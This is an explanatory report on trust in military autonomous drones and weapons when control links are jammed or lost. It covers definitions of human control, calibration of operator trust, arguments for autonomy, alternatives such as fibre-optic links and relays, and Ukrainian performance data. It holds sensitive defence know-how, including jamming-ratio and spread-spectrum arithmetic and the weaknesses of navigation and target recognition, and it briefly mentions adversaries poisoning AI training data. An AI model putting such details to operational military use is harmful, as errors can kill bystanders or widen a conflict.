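# Trust in military autonomous systems in denied and contested environments, and the case for high-stakes use

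## What is a denied or contested environment, and what does trust mean here?

Military autonomous systems are aircraft (most familiarly drones), ground vehicles, boats and munitions that carry out at least part of a mission without a person steering them. Most still depend on a control link, which carries sensor data to an operator and commands back to the machine. The operator may be part of a larger crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew for a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine at three to six people: a pilot, someone to monitor the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

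If an enemy cuts the link mid-mission, none of those people can watch the machine, correct it or call it back, so any reliance on it has to be based on what people knew before launch. This matters most in high-stakes use, where an error can kill the wrong people, lose the mission or widen the conflict. Planners have also stopped treating lost connections as rare. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity.

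Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three separate questions: how well a machine works on its own, how far its operators are willing to depend on it, and whether the rules permit its use. Operators may trust a system that is unreliable or forbidden, or leave a reliable one unused because they don't trust it.

### What an enemy can take away

In a denied environment, an enemy prevents the use of a service such as radio links or satellite navigation. In a contested environment, the enemy interferes with such services, but they may work some of the time. The US military calls poor or absent connectivity DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent and limited). REDCOM's *C2 That Keeps Fighting When the Network Goes Dark*, a page from a company that sells communications equipment, defines each term. Denied means there is no signal. Degraded means the signal arrives slowly or with errors, intermittent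 means the connection drops unpredictably, and limited means there is so little bandwidth that someone must choose which messages get through.

DDIL describes the state of a connection, whatever the cause. Daniels lists jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as causes. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, who work for the US Army and Britain's defence laboratory, add environmental and systemic causes in a concept paper on military networks. A drone loses contact with its operator when it flies behind a ridge or over the horizon, just as it does when an enemy jams it. An operator looking at a frozen picture may not be able to tell which has happened.

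Jamming puts out so much noise on a signal's frequencies that the receiver can no longer pick out the real message. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming is usually noticeable because the signal disappears, and the machine can then switch to a fallback behaviour that its makers or operators have set, such as returning, waiting, aborting or continuing. A spoofed receiver may show nothing wrong, in which case no fallback starts.

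The control link is the most obvious thing to attack. Without it, the operator receives no pictures and can't send commands, and so can't confirm a target, change a route or call off an attack. The machine loses the operator's judgement and any steering sent by radio. CSIS says most current systems have nothing on board to take over, so they fall out of the sky or drift off course. Pictures and commands travel in opposite directions, so one can fail without the other. An operator may then watch an attack without being able to stop it, or send commands without seeing their effect.

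Satellite navigation is separate from the control link. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint by the time they reach the ground that a fairly modest jammer can drown them out. The machine then has to estimate its position by other means, such as motion sensors, whose errors build up over time, or comparing camera images with a stored map. An operator whose control link still works can still see through the camera but no longer has a dependable position for the machine on the map. Spoofing is worse, because the machine may follow false signals to the wrong place. It also undermines limits that people set in advance, since an instruction to attack only inside a certain area is only as reliable as the machine's estimate of its position. A US Department of Defense page on Army training for a "denied, degraded and disrupted" space environment lists questions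 for commanders, including whether operators understand how satellite-dependent equipment behaves under interference.

The third loss, which gets less attention, is access to data and computing power held elsewhere. Many military systems rely on remote sources for current maps, the positions of friendly troops, lists of sites that must not be hit, or software too large to run on a small aircraft. *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) argues that the more a force depends on data, the more exposed it is to disconnection, jamming and cyber denial. Some of that exposure comes from the way engineers write software. According to MITRE's *Tactical Edge Characterization Framework Volume 1*, many common designs assume a reliable network with unlimited bandwidth and almost no delay, which troops in the field often lack. When the connection fails, the operator loses the wider picture of the battle.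 The machine keeps working with the data and software it carried at launch, and that data becomes outdated because friendly units, for example, may have moved.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy is better understood as a property of particular functions, such as flying, navigating, finding targets and attacking, than as a property of a whole machine. A drone can be autonomous in some of these functions and not in others. An autopilot that holds a drone level automates a small part of flying. Software that matches camera images to a map automates navigation, and can make up for lost GPS without being involved in choosing what to attack.

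In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack by small quadcopters on airfields deep inside Russia, operators and onboard software divided the work. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision software, and detonate on impact. These capabilities include terminal guidance, which is onboard steering that carries a drone to an already selected target after the control link is lost.

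It is unclear how far any military has gone beyond this. CSIS reports that target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but that no one has fielded a system with true end-to-end autonomy, although the same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It says Russia's V2U has come closest. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then crashes into what it finds, and Just Security cites reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. On the US side, Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published in August 2026, finds that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots.

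### Who decides on an attack

Most of the controversy concerns the last function, attack, where people classify weapons by how much control a human keeps. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each target before the weapon attacks it. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the person who launched the weapon can neither approve its targets nor stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09.

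Most definitions used in the debate come from that directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though the White House ordered an update in June 2026. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" (that is, choose and attack them) without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator decides what to attack.

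The directive's glossary classes an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further human input. Summaries of the directive often treat it instead as the middle of three levels. Supervision is an extra safeguard that depends on the control link. If the link fails, the weapon can carry on unsupervised unless its fallback behaviour stops it. A weapon that needs human approval for each target cannot begin a new attack without the link, though it may be able to finish one that a human approved before the link failed. This is why terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous.

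How much a human can approve in advance depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes general classes of target and also specific types, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a case that the wording doesn't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Somebody could ask the commander over a working link, but without one the answer has to be programmed into the drones before launch.

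The word "intend" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also makes the category depend on how people use a weapon, as well as on what it can do. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security judges that the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each attack. The Altius could therefore be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS would extend that definition to software that assigns targets to many drones at once, arguing that the decision to strike is moving to that software.

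### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The paper separates this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but not have time to switch it on, while a soldier with orders and no alternative may launch a drone without trusting it.

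Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Lee and See distinguish attitude from intention, which is probably right for laboratory work. But when a machine is beyond its operator's reach, the 1995 definition is useful because it makes explicit the possible lack of monitoring or control, which Lee and See's leaves implicit. A workable definition for military purposes is an operator's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would do harm.

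Trustworthiness is how dependable a system actually is for a stated task under stated conditions. Lee and See treat it as equivalent to the automation's capability. The conditions are easy to forget, but the directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and malfunctions. By that standard, a drone that finds every target on a quiet test range but goes astray under jamming has failed, even if every component worked as designed.

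Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. In Lee and See's account, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it can lead people to rely on the system where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it leads people to reject a system that would have helped them. In their example, a group of paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

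People can have high trust in automation without overtrusting it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7 per cent. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though Lee and See say this explanation needs further study.

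A single level of trust in a drone is too crude. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If jamming halves a drone's chance of reaching its target and the operator's confidence barely changes, resolution is poor. Trust also varies in specificity. An operator whose trust is functionally specific might trust a drone's navigation but doubt its target recognition. An operator whose trust is temporally specific would trust the drone less in the afternoon if the enemy had moved a jammer forward since the morning.

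Lee and See propose that people base such judgements on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). When the link is lost, the operator can't see how the system is currently performing, but still has its past record and some understanding of how it works and what it is for. Lee and See report, from research on trust between people, that trust based on only one kind of information can be fragile.

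CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that defence researchers had put less effort into studying trust directly than into engineering features meant to "build trust into the system", such as transparency and robustness. CSET considers those features necessary but insufficient. Better engineering makes a system more trustworthy, but operators' trust may be no better calibrated if they do not notice the improvement or already had too much confidence in the system.

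Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as a form of inappropriate reliance in which users defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Unlike overtrust, it is a matter of behavior, so a tired operator with a long queue of alerts may approve one without checking it properly, even with little trust in the software. When an enemy is about to cut the communications link, the operator's last chance to check may be when approving a target the machine has proposed.

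## Why do militaries want autonomous systems for high-stakes missions in such places?

Some of the missions that matter most to militaries take place where a control link is least likely to last. They include strikes behind an enemy's air defences, flights by uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters, undersea work and defence against massed drones. Advocates give several arguments for using autonomy there. Only two, about lost links and radio silence, are arguments for letting a machine act beyond its operator's reach. The others are arguments for automating particular tasks, and they apply equally when the link works.

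### Where the case comes from

Much of the case comes from the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. At the time, people remotely steered the vast majority of the military's uncrewed vehicles. The board said more autonomy is valuable when decisions must be quick, there is too much data or too many kinds of it, communications are intermittent, an operation has many parts to coordinate, a mission is dangerous, or a mission lasts longer than people can endure. It urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, partly because adversaries could buy much of the same technology.

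Communications were only one item on that list. The board was also cautious about weapons. It described a squadron of autonomous aircraft that would support ground troops. Links to users and commanders would help, it wrote, but "are required only when lethal force is a factor". The squadron could therefore scout, jam and pass on messages while cut off, but would need a link to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* notes that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth. This is a serious gap in an argument for high-stakes use, because the harm from failure matters as much as the benefit.

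Ten years later, Daniels treats poor communications as the normal condition of the next major war. The Atlantic Council report gives two examples of how AI could help: autonomous systems that keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operator, and software that helps troops make sense of an incomplete picture of the battle. Neither is a weapon that chooses its own targets. Daniels also distinguishes acquiring AI that works in such conditions from getting troops to trust it and use it responsibly, and thinks the technology has advanced faster than the authorities, testing and training needed for that trust and responsible use.

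Four companies supported the report: Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case. Leidos is a large defence contractor, and Primer AI and Latent AI sell AI software for military use. The Atlantic Council says its donors agree to leave it in control of the content. The presumption that communication links will fail is plausible after years of jamming in Ukraine, but it is a planning assumption, not a measured forecast. It is a good reason to buy better radios and train crews to operate without communications, but a weaker reason to let a weapon attack without a link, because a commander who expects to lose contact can also decide not to launch.

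### Finishing the mission after the link fails

The most direct argument is that an autonomous machine can carry on when a remotely controlled one would crash or turn back. This ability matters more near the target, where jamming is usually worst. Radio power weakens with the square of distance. Suppose an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power through similar antennas in open air, and the jammer is beside the target. When the drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the jamming signal it receives is 100 times stronger than the operator's. At 100 metres from the jammer, the ratio is roughly 10,000.

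A small attack drone is therefore most likely to lose its link in the last moments of an attack, after the operator has seen and chosen the target. Terminal guidance then steers the drone to that target, which the operator may have chosen only seconds earlier. If the guidance fails, usually only the drone is lost, but it can also hit a bystander or a friendly vehicle near the target.

The machine must do much more in a strike deep behind air defences. It may be out of contact for an hour or more, and the target may move in that time, so the machine might have to navigate, search and choose for itself. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a machine without it "goes inert". ARI adds that nobody can recall the weapon in those conditions, so the risks of unintended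 attacks and escalation are also highest there. In its view, the cases for and against fully autonomous attack rest on the same facts. This is persuasive for deep strikes, where an error could hit the wrong target in another country with nobody able to intervene, but less so for terminal guidance, where a person has just picked the target.

### Staying silent

Militaries sometimes want to turn off the communications link themselves, because any transmission, whether an operator's commands or a drone's video, can reveal the sender's location. The Defense Science Board wanted aircraft that could keep working when stealth required a communications blackout. To avoid detection, some units in Ukraine have taken the smaller step of lowering the resolution of the images their drones send back, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

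Autonomy is harder to avoid underwater because radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and can alert anyone listening. An undersea vehicle is therefore out of contact for much of its mission even when nobody is jamming it. The board proposed a three-year experiment, estimated at $60 million, in which an uncrewed submarine up to about 100 feet long would carry smaller torpedo-like vehicles to a chokepoint. These would wait there as mobile mines, compare the sounds and radio emissions of passing ships with a database, and attack those that matched. A message disguised as ship noise or the sounds of sea animals could activate them.

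In this design, a person controls when the minefield is live, and software selects which ships to attack. This is looser than the condition the board set for its aircraft squadron. A mistake could sink a merchant ship or bring a neutral country into the war.

A machine that never transmits can still receive signals, however, so a commander could broadcast a recall order without requiring a reply. The commander could not monitor the machine but might still be able to stop it, whereas jamming can block both the machine's reports and the commander's orders.

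### Reacting in seconds

A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in about 36 seconds. In that time the crew must detect it, identify it and fire, perhaps at several missiles at once. The board described air and missile defences with a manual mode, in which an operator helps identify each target before launching an interceptor, and an automatic mode, in which the operator is only on the loop. ARI points out that the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship-defence system and the Patriot missile battery have for decades been able to fire without a human decision on each shot.

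This is a strong argument for fast automatic decisions, but a weak one for operating without supervision. The people who run a ship's defences are normally aboard and connected to its weapons by wiring that a jammer cannot disrupt, so they stay in contact even if they have too little time to intervene. The risks are also unusual, because a false alarm can bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft, but waiting can lose the ship.

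When many drones attack at once, their number can be a bigger problem than their speed. CSIS estimates that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Shaheds are slow, propeller-driven aircraft, so a crew facing one might have several minutes to respond. Dozens arriving together may leave no time to track each one and assign an interceptor to it. Software could do the tracking and assigning while a person approves the engagement of a whole group, as long as there are no other aircraft in the area that it might mistake for a drone.

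### One operator for many machines

Drone pilots are scarce. A trainer in a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard told Gosselin-Malo (2025, *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*) that a newcomer needs at least three months to reach beginner level. Pilots must know enough engineering to repair a crashed drone in the field. A single strike can also occupy several people, so an army may run short of crews before it runs short of cheap drones.

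The Defense Science Board imagined 10 to 40 aircraft providing cover for small units spread over a large area. Soldiers would ask for what they needed through a phone app or an earpiece, and the aircraft would divide up the work without anyone setting their routes or monitoring their flight. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with fighters, also need to fly themselves. Even with a perfect communications link, a fighter pilot cannot steer several other aircraft while flying one.

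A pilot's mistake usually leads to the loss of one drone, but aircraft in such a group that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once. If they are jets flying close to crewed fighters, they could collide or attack friendly aircraft. The machines may also need to exchange data with one another, which gives an enemy more links to jam. To deal with this, the board proposed a network that tolerates delay, in which aircraft would exchange information whenever they could reach a neighbour and otherwise carry on with what they had.

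### Keeping people out of danger

Mine clearance is the clearest example. At the time of the Defense Science Board's report, every method the US Navy used put people in the minefield, and its minehunting ships had crews of more than 80. The board wanted an undersea vehicle that would find and identify mines in a single trip, asking a distant operator to confirm its finds whenever it could get a message through. A missed mine could sink the next ship to pass, so the stakes are high. But mine clearance is easier to defend than most other uses in this section, because a false alarm mostly wastes time and explosives, and the machine is unlikely to kill the wrong people.

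Remote control protects operators too, so this argument supports autonomy only where a link won't hold or where remote control would need too many people. Sending a machine that can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians also protects the attacker's troops by shifting the danger to civilians. The board itself asked whether saving lives might leave the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives". The Carnegie Endowment warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and lower the threshold for conflict.

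### Keeping up with rivals

In 2016, the board pointed to a $400 quadcopter with autonomous flight control sold on Alibaba, and to the Haiyan, a Chinese undersea vehicle that could travel 1,000 kilometres and stay out for 30 days. It also asked how the United States could compensate for adversaries having different rules on lethal autonomous systems. The worry is that a force will lose if its weapons need human permission to attack and its adversary's don't.

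The argument supports every mission, so it helps little in choosing between them. Militaries may need better defences against a rival's drone swarm rather than a swarm of their own, and the board recommended a dedicated effort to develop ways of countering autonomous systems. ARI adds that adversaries will corrupt the systems' training data or feed them deceptive inputs, making heavy reliance on autonomy a weakness.

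Speed may also help less than its advocates expect. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AI helped the US military strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, yet the US has struggled to achieve favourable strategic results from the bombardment. If a race leads both sides to field systems before they understand them, a failure could lead to a wider war. The Atlantic Council, writing about NATO, finds that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception and miscalculation, though it does not think that AI by itself raises or lowers the nuclear threshold.

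### From argument to policy

The race has nonetheless become the official reason for moving quickly. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. It directs officials to treat moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their users intend. One of its seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy lists some testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to be removed, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy may have their funding reviewed.

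The unclassified text bases its case on speed and rivalry and does not mention jamming or lost links. Speed and rivalry are the arguments least relevant to whether a machine should be trusted when it is out of contact.

Replicator, an earlier programme, shows how hard it has been to turn such ambitions into equipment. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months (DefenseScoop, 2025). The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to make an enemy spend expensive interceptors on cheap drones. The Pentagon's first choices included the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and the Altius-600 drone, and it picked seven companies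 to supply software for autonomy and control.

Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, and T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, said in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) that he believed it had been on track when he left. The contracts are progress, but the stated goal was to get the drones to troops by the deadline, and Replicator missed it. The Pentagon later moved the portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025).

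The shortfall is better evidence about how the military buys and builds drones than about whether autonomy works. The Congressional Research Service also questions whether the chosen systems have the range for a war in the Pacific and can cope with the weather there. These doubts bear more directly on the mission, because a drone that cannot reach the target area gains nothing from being able to operate there alone.

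A larger reorganisation is now under way. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. He said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to both buy and use drones, and to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a branch of the armed forces. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

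As of early December 2026, the command is still a plan. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo with the team's schedule, dated November 30, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass any. Funding is also uncertain. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

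### What the alternatives can do

Autonomy is one answer to jamming, and replacing the radio link with a cable is another. The Carnegie Endowment reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic line back to the pilot. Jammers can't affect the signal in the fibre, hills and the horizon don't block it, and it gives off no radio signal for an enemy to trace. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, which removes much of the need for terminal guidance in short-range strikes near the front line.

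The reel of fibre-optic cable adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres at most. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so a cable doesn't ease the shortage of crews. A cable doesn't necessarily keep people out of danger either. The Navy's Seafox mine-disposal vehicle, for example, was guided by wire from a crewed vessel, which had to enter the minefield.

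A relay, usually another drone or aircraft, receives the operator's signal and passes it on. This is often enough when the only obstacle is a ridge or the horizon. A relay can also help against jamming, because it sends the signal to the drone from closer range. In the earlier example, commands from a relay 1 kilometre from the drone would arrive 100 times stronger than those from an operator 10 kilometres away, and as strong as the signal from a jammer at the same distance as the relay. A crewed fighter can act as the relay for the uncrewed jets beside it. But the relay has to fly and transmit close to the same defences, and if the enemy shoots it down, every machine that depends on it loses contact at once. Satellites can relay signals without flying near the defences, but an enemy can jam them or attack them with anti-satellite weapons.

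Radios can also resist jamming by changing frequency rapidly or by spreading a signal over a wide band. The Ukrainian trainer whom Gosselin-Malo interviewed studies which frequencies Russian jammers cover and directs pilots to the gaps, but says that many Russian systems now cover almost all of them. Spreading the signal works by giving up speed. The improvement is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate:

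gain ≈ bandwidth ÷ data rate

Over a bandwidth of 10 megahertz, steering commands sent at 10,000 bits a second gain a factor of about 1,000. That would overcome the hundredfold disadvantage at 1 kilometre in the earlier example, but not the 10,000-fold disadvantage at 100 metres. A simple recall code sent at 100 bits a second would gain a factor of about 100,000 and could get through at both distances, but a more powerful jammer would change the result.

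A military may still be able to stop a machine it can no longer steer. A slow recall signal could be very useful for a drone that will search for an hour, though it would come too late for one already 100 metres from its target. A military that wants to send weapons out of contact therefore has reason to try such a signal first. The cost and weight of the equipment are easier to accept on a large aircraft than on a small disposable drone.

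A crewed aircraft needs no control link because the people making the judgements are on board. This suits missions where the target is hard to identify and a mistake would be grave. But it puts the crew within reach of air defences, and few countries have many such aircraft to lose. Crews also tire, so they cannot carry out a month-long patrol as the Haiyan can. A missile that flies to stored coordinates may need neither a crew nor software that chooses what to attack to hit a fixed target such as a bridge.

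The hardest targets to reach by any of these means are ones that move far behind strong air defences, such as mobile missile launchers. A launcher there is too distant for a cable, a relay might not survive nearby, and a crew sent to attack it could be killed. Attacking it would also require the machine to do the most alone: find the launcher, tell it apart from an ordinary truck, and attack without anyone checking the choice.

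## How well do autonomous systems work once the link is cut?

Current onboard software is fairly good at terminal guidance, in which it takes over steering from the operator and flies the drone into a target that a person has already picked. It is less dependable at navigating without satellite positioning, and there is little public evidence that its target recognition can pick the right target without an operator.

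### Navigating without satellites

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and adds up every movement after that, using sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, so jamming can't affect it, and it works in darkness and smoke. But small errors build up quickly. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount, then

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

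A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. More precise sensors drift more slowly but cost too much for a drone that flies once.

Visual odometry slows the drift. Software tracks distinctive points on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, from one camera frame to the next and calculates how far the drone has travelled. This takes light, a clean lens and ground with enough detail, so it works poorly in darkness or smoke and over snowfields or open water. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first use the method only below 30 metres, because their cameras found too few usable features from higher up. The company has since raised the limit to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous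 Warfare*, a March 2025 study for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

Both methods only measure movement from a starting point, so their errors accumulate. Map matching can correct these errors by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images or terrain data. An industry representative told CSIS that some of Ukraine's long-range strike drones navigate this way. They have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, usually on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Map matching fails if the ground no longer looks like the stored picture, for example after heavy snow or shelling.

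Map matching works best at high altitude, where satellite images resemble what the camera records. The Carnegie Endowment points out that there are no equivalent reference images for low-flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that pilots fly through an onboard camera. From a few metres up, the camera records a treeline from the side, and few militaries have such images of ground they have never visited.

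The most dependable systems combine several kinds of sensor. Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, merges data from cameras, motion sensors and GPS into one running estimate of its position. In 2024 it flew successfully at a Ukrainian test range with seven powerful jammers operating. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Because the drone could still transmit, the flight is good evidence that it can navigate under jamming, but not that it can work entirely alone. The V-BAT costs about a million dollars, and a small disposable drone can't carry the same equipment.

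Cheaper drones use simpler systems. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise-control mode that pilots switch on when their screens show heavy interference. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it clears the jamming. This is enough to cross a narrow jammed zone, though wind could push the drone off course.

Even light rain can disrupt visual navigation. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a training-field test in which rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The drone then corrected itself and found its target, a parked car. In combat, the target might have left by then.

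Militaries can also protect the satellite signal instead of replacing it. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute this year's improvement to modernised satellite equipment. Protecting the signal may be simpler for bombs aimed at fixed coordinates, which need no camera to find their target.

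### Recognising objects

Automatic target recognition software detects something of interest, classifies it (as a tank or a person, for instance) and tracks it as it moves. A typical system gives each detected object a label and a score, and its makers set the threshold score above which an object counts as a target. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also more false ones.

CSIS found that the typical recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, puts a camera and computer into a module the size of a bar of soap. Its maker says it can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to them from 1 kilometre away.

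Fog, rain, snow and darkness all weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. Radar and sound detection are alternatives, but they also have limits. Streets full of vehicles and rubble confuse both software and trained operators. Small computers also reduce accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the best object detectors available for onboard devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

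### Steering the last few hundred metres

In a terminal guidance system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot chooses a target in the video feed and flips a switch. The software draws a box around the target, one algorithm follows the box from frame to frame, and another turns its position into steering commands. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. All of this software runs on the drone.

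Simpler trackers follow a pattern of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow or under trees. The Fourth Law's newer software is meant to recognise the vehicle as the same object when its appearance changes. Either way, the camera needs a reasonably clear view, and the pilot needs a picture for long enough to make the choice.

The method has been useful in Ukraine because a pilot can lock on from outside the area covered by portable jammers. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's November 2025 summary of reporting by Le Monde, says that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module can steer a drone for the last 400–500 metres. Long-range jamming is harder to overcome, because the pilot may lose the picture before finding any target.

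Terminal guidance can help even when the link works, because Ukrainian pilots' signals can arrive two to three seconds late. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. But precision is still limited. CSIS says operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone is likely to strike a tank but not necessarily its weakest point, and may disable the tank without destroying it.

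### The Ukrainian success rates

The best-known figure for this technology comes from the same CSIS study, which says that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study includes last-mile guidance, its term for terminal guidance, under autonomous navigation. The average number of drones for each success is

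drones per success = 1 ÷ success rate

At the lower rates, a successful attack takes 5 to 10 drones on average, compared with about 1.3 to 1.4 at the higher rates. This roughly fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can often do what once took eight or nine. The gap widens if a commander wants to be nearly certain of success. Two drones that each have a 75 per cent chance of success give a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, while it would take about 17 drones with a 15 per cent chance each to reach the same level. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful when every drone faces the same fog or jammer.

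CSIS says that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but it did not get them from a trial. The study doesn't report how many flights the figures are based on or compare similar missions with and without the software. Agreement among experienced users is stronger evidence than one company's claim, but some of the interviewees sell these systems, and people can agree on a number because they have all heard it before.

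The figures are also not entirely consistent. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The study also reports operators' estimates that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15 per cent of the time, and those flown by highly skilled pilots 30–50 per cent. Software that succeeds 70–80 per cent of the time does so only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as those skilled pilots. Much of its value may therefore lie in making beginners as effective as experts. CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

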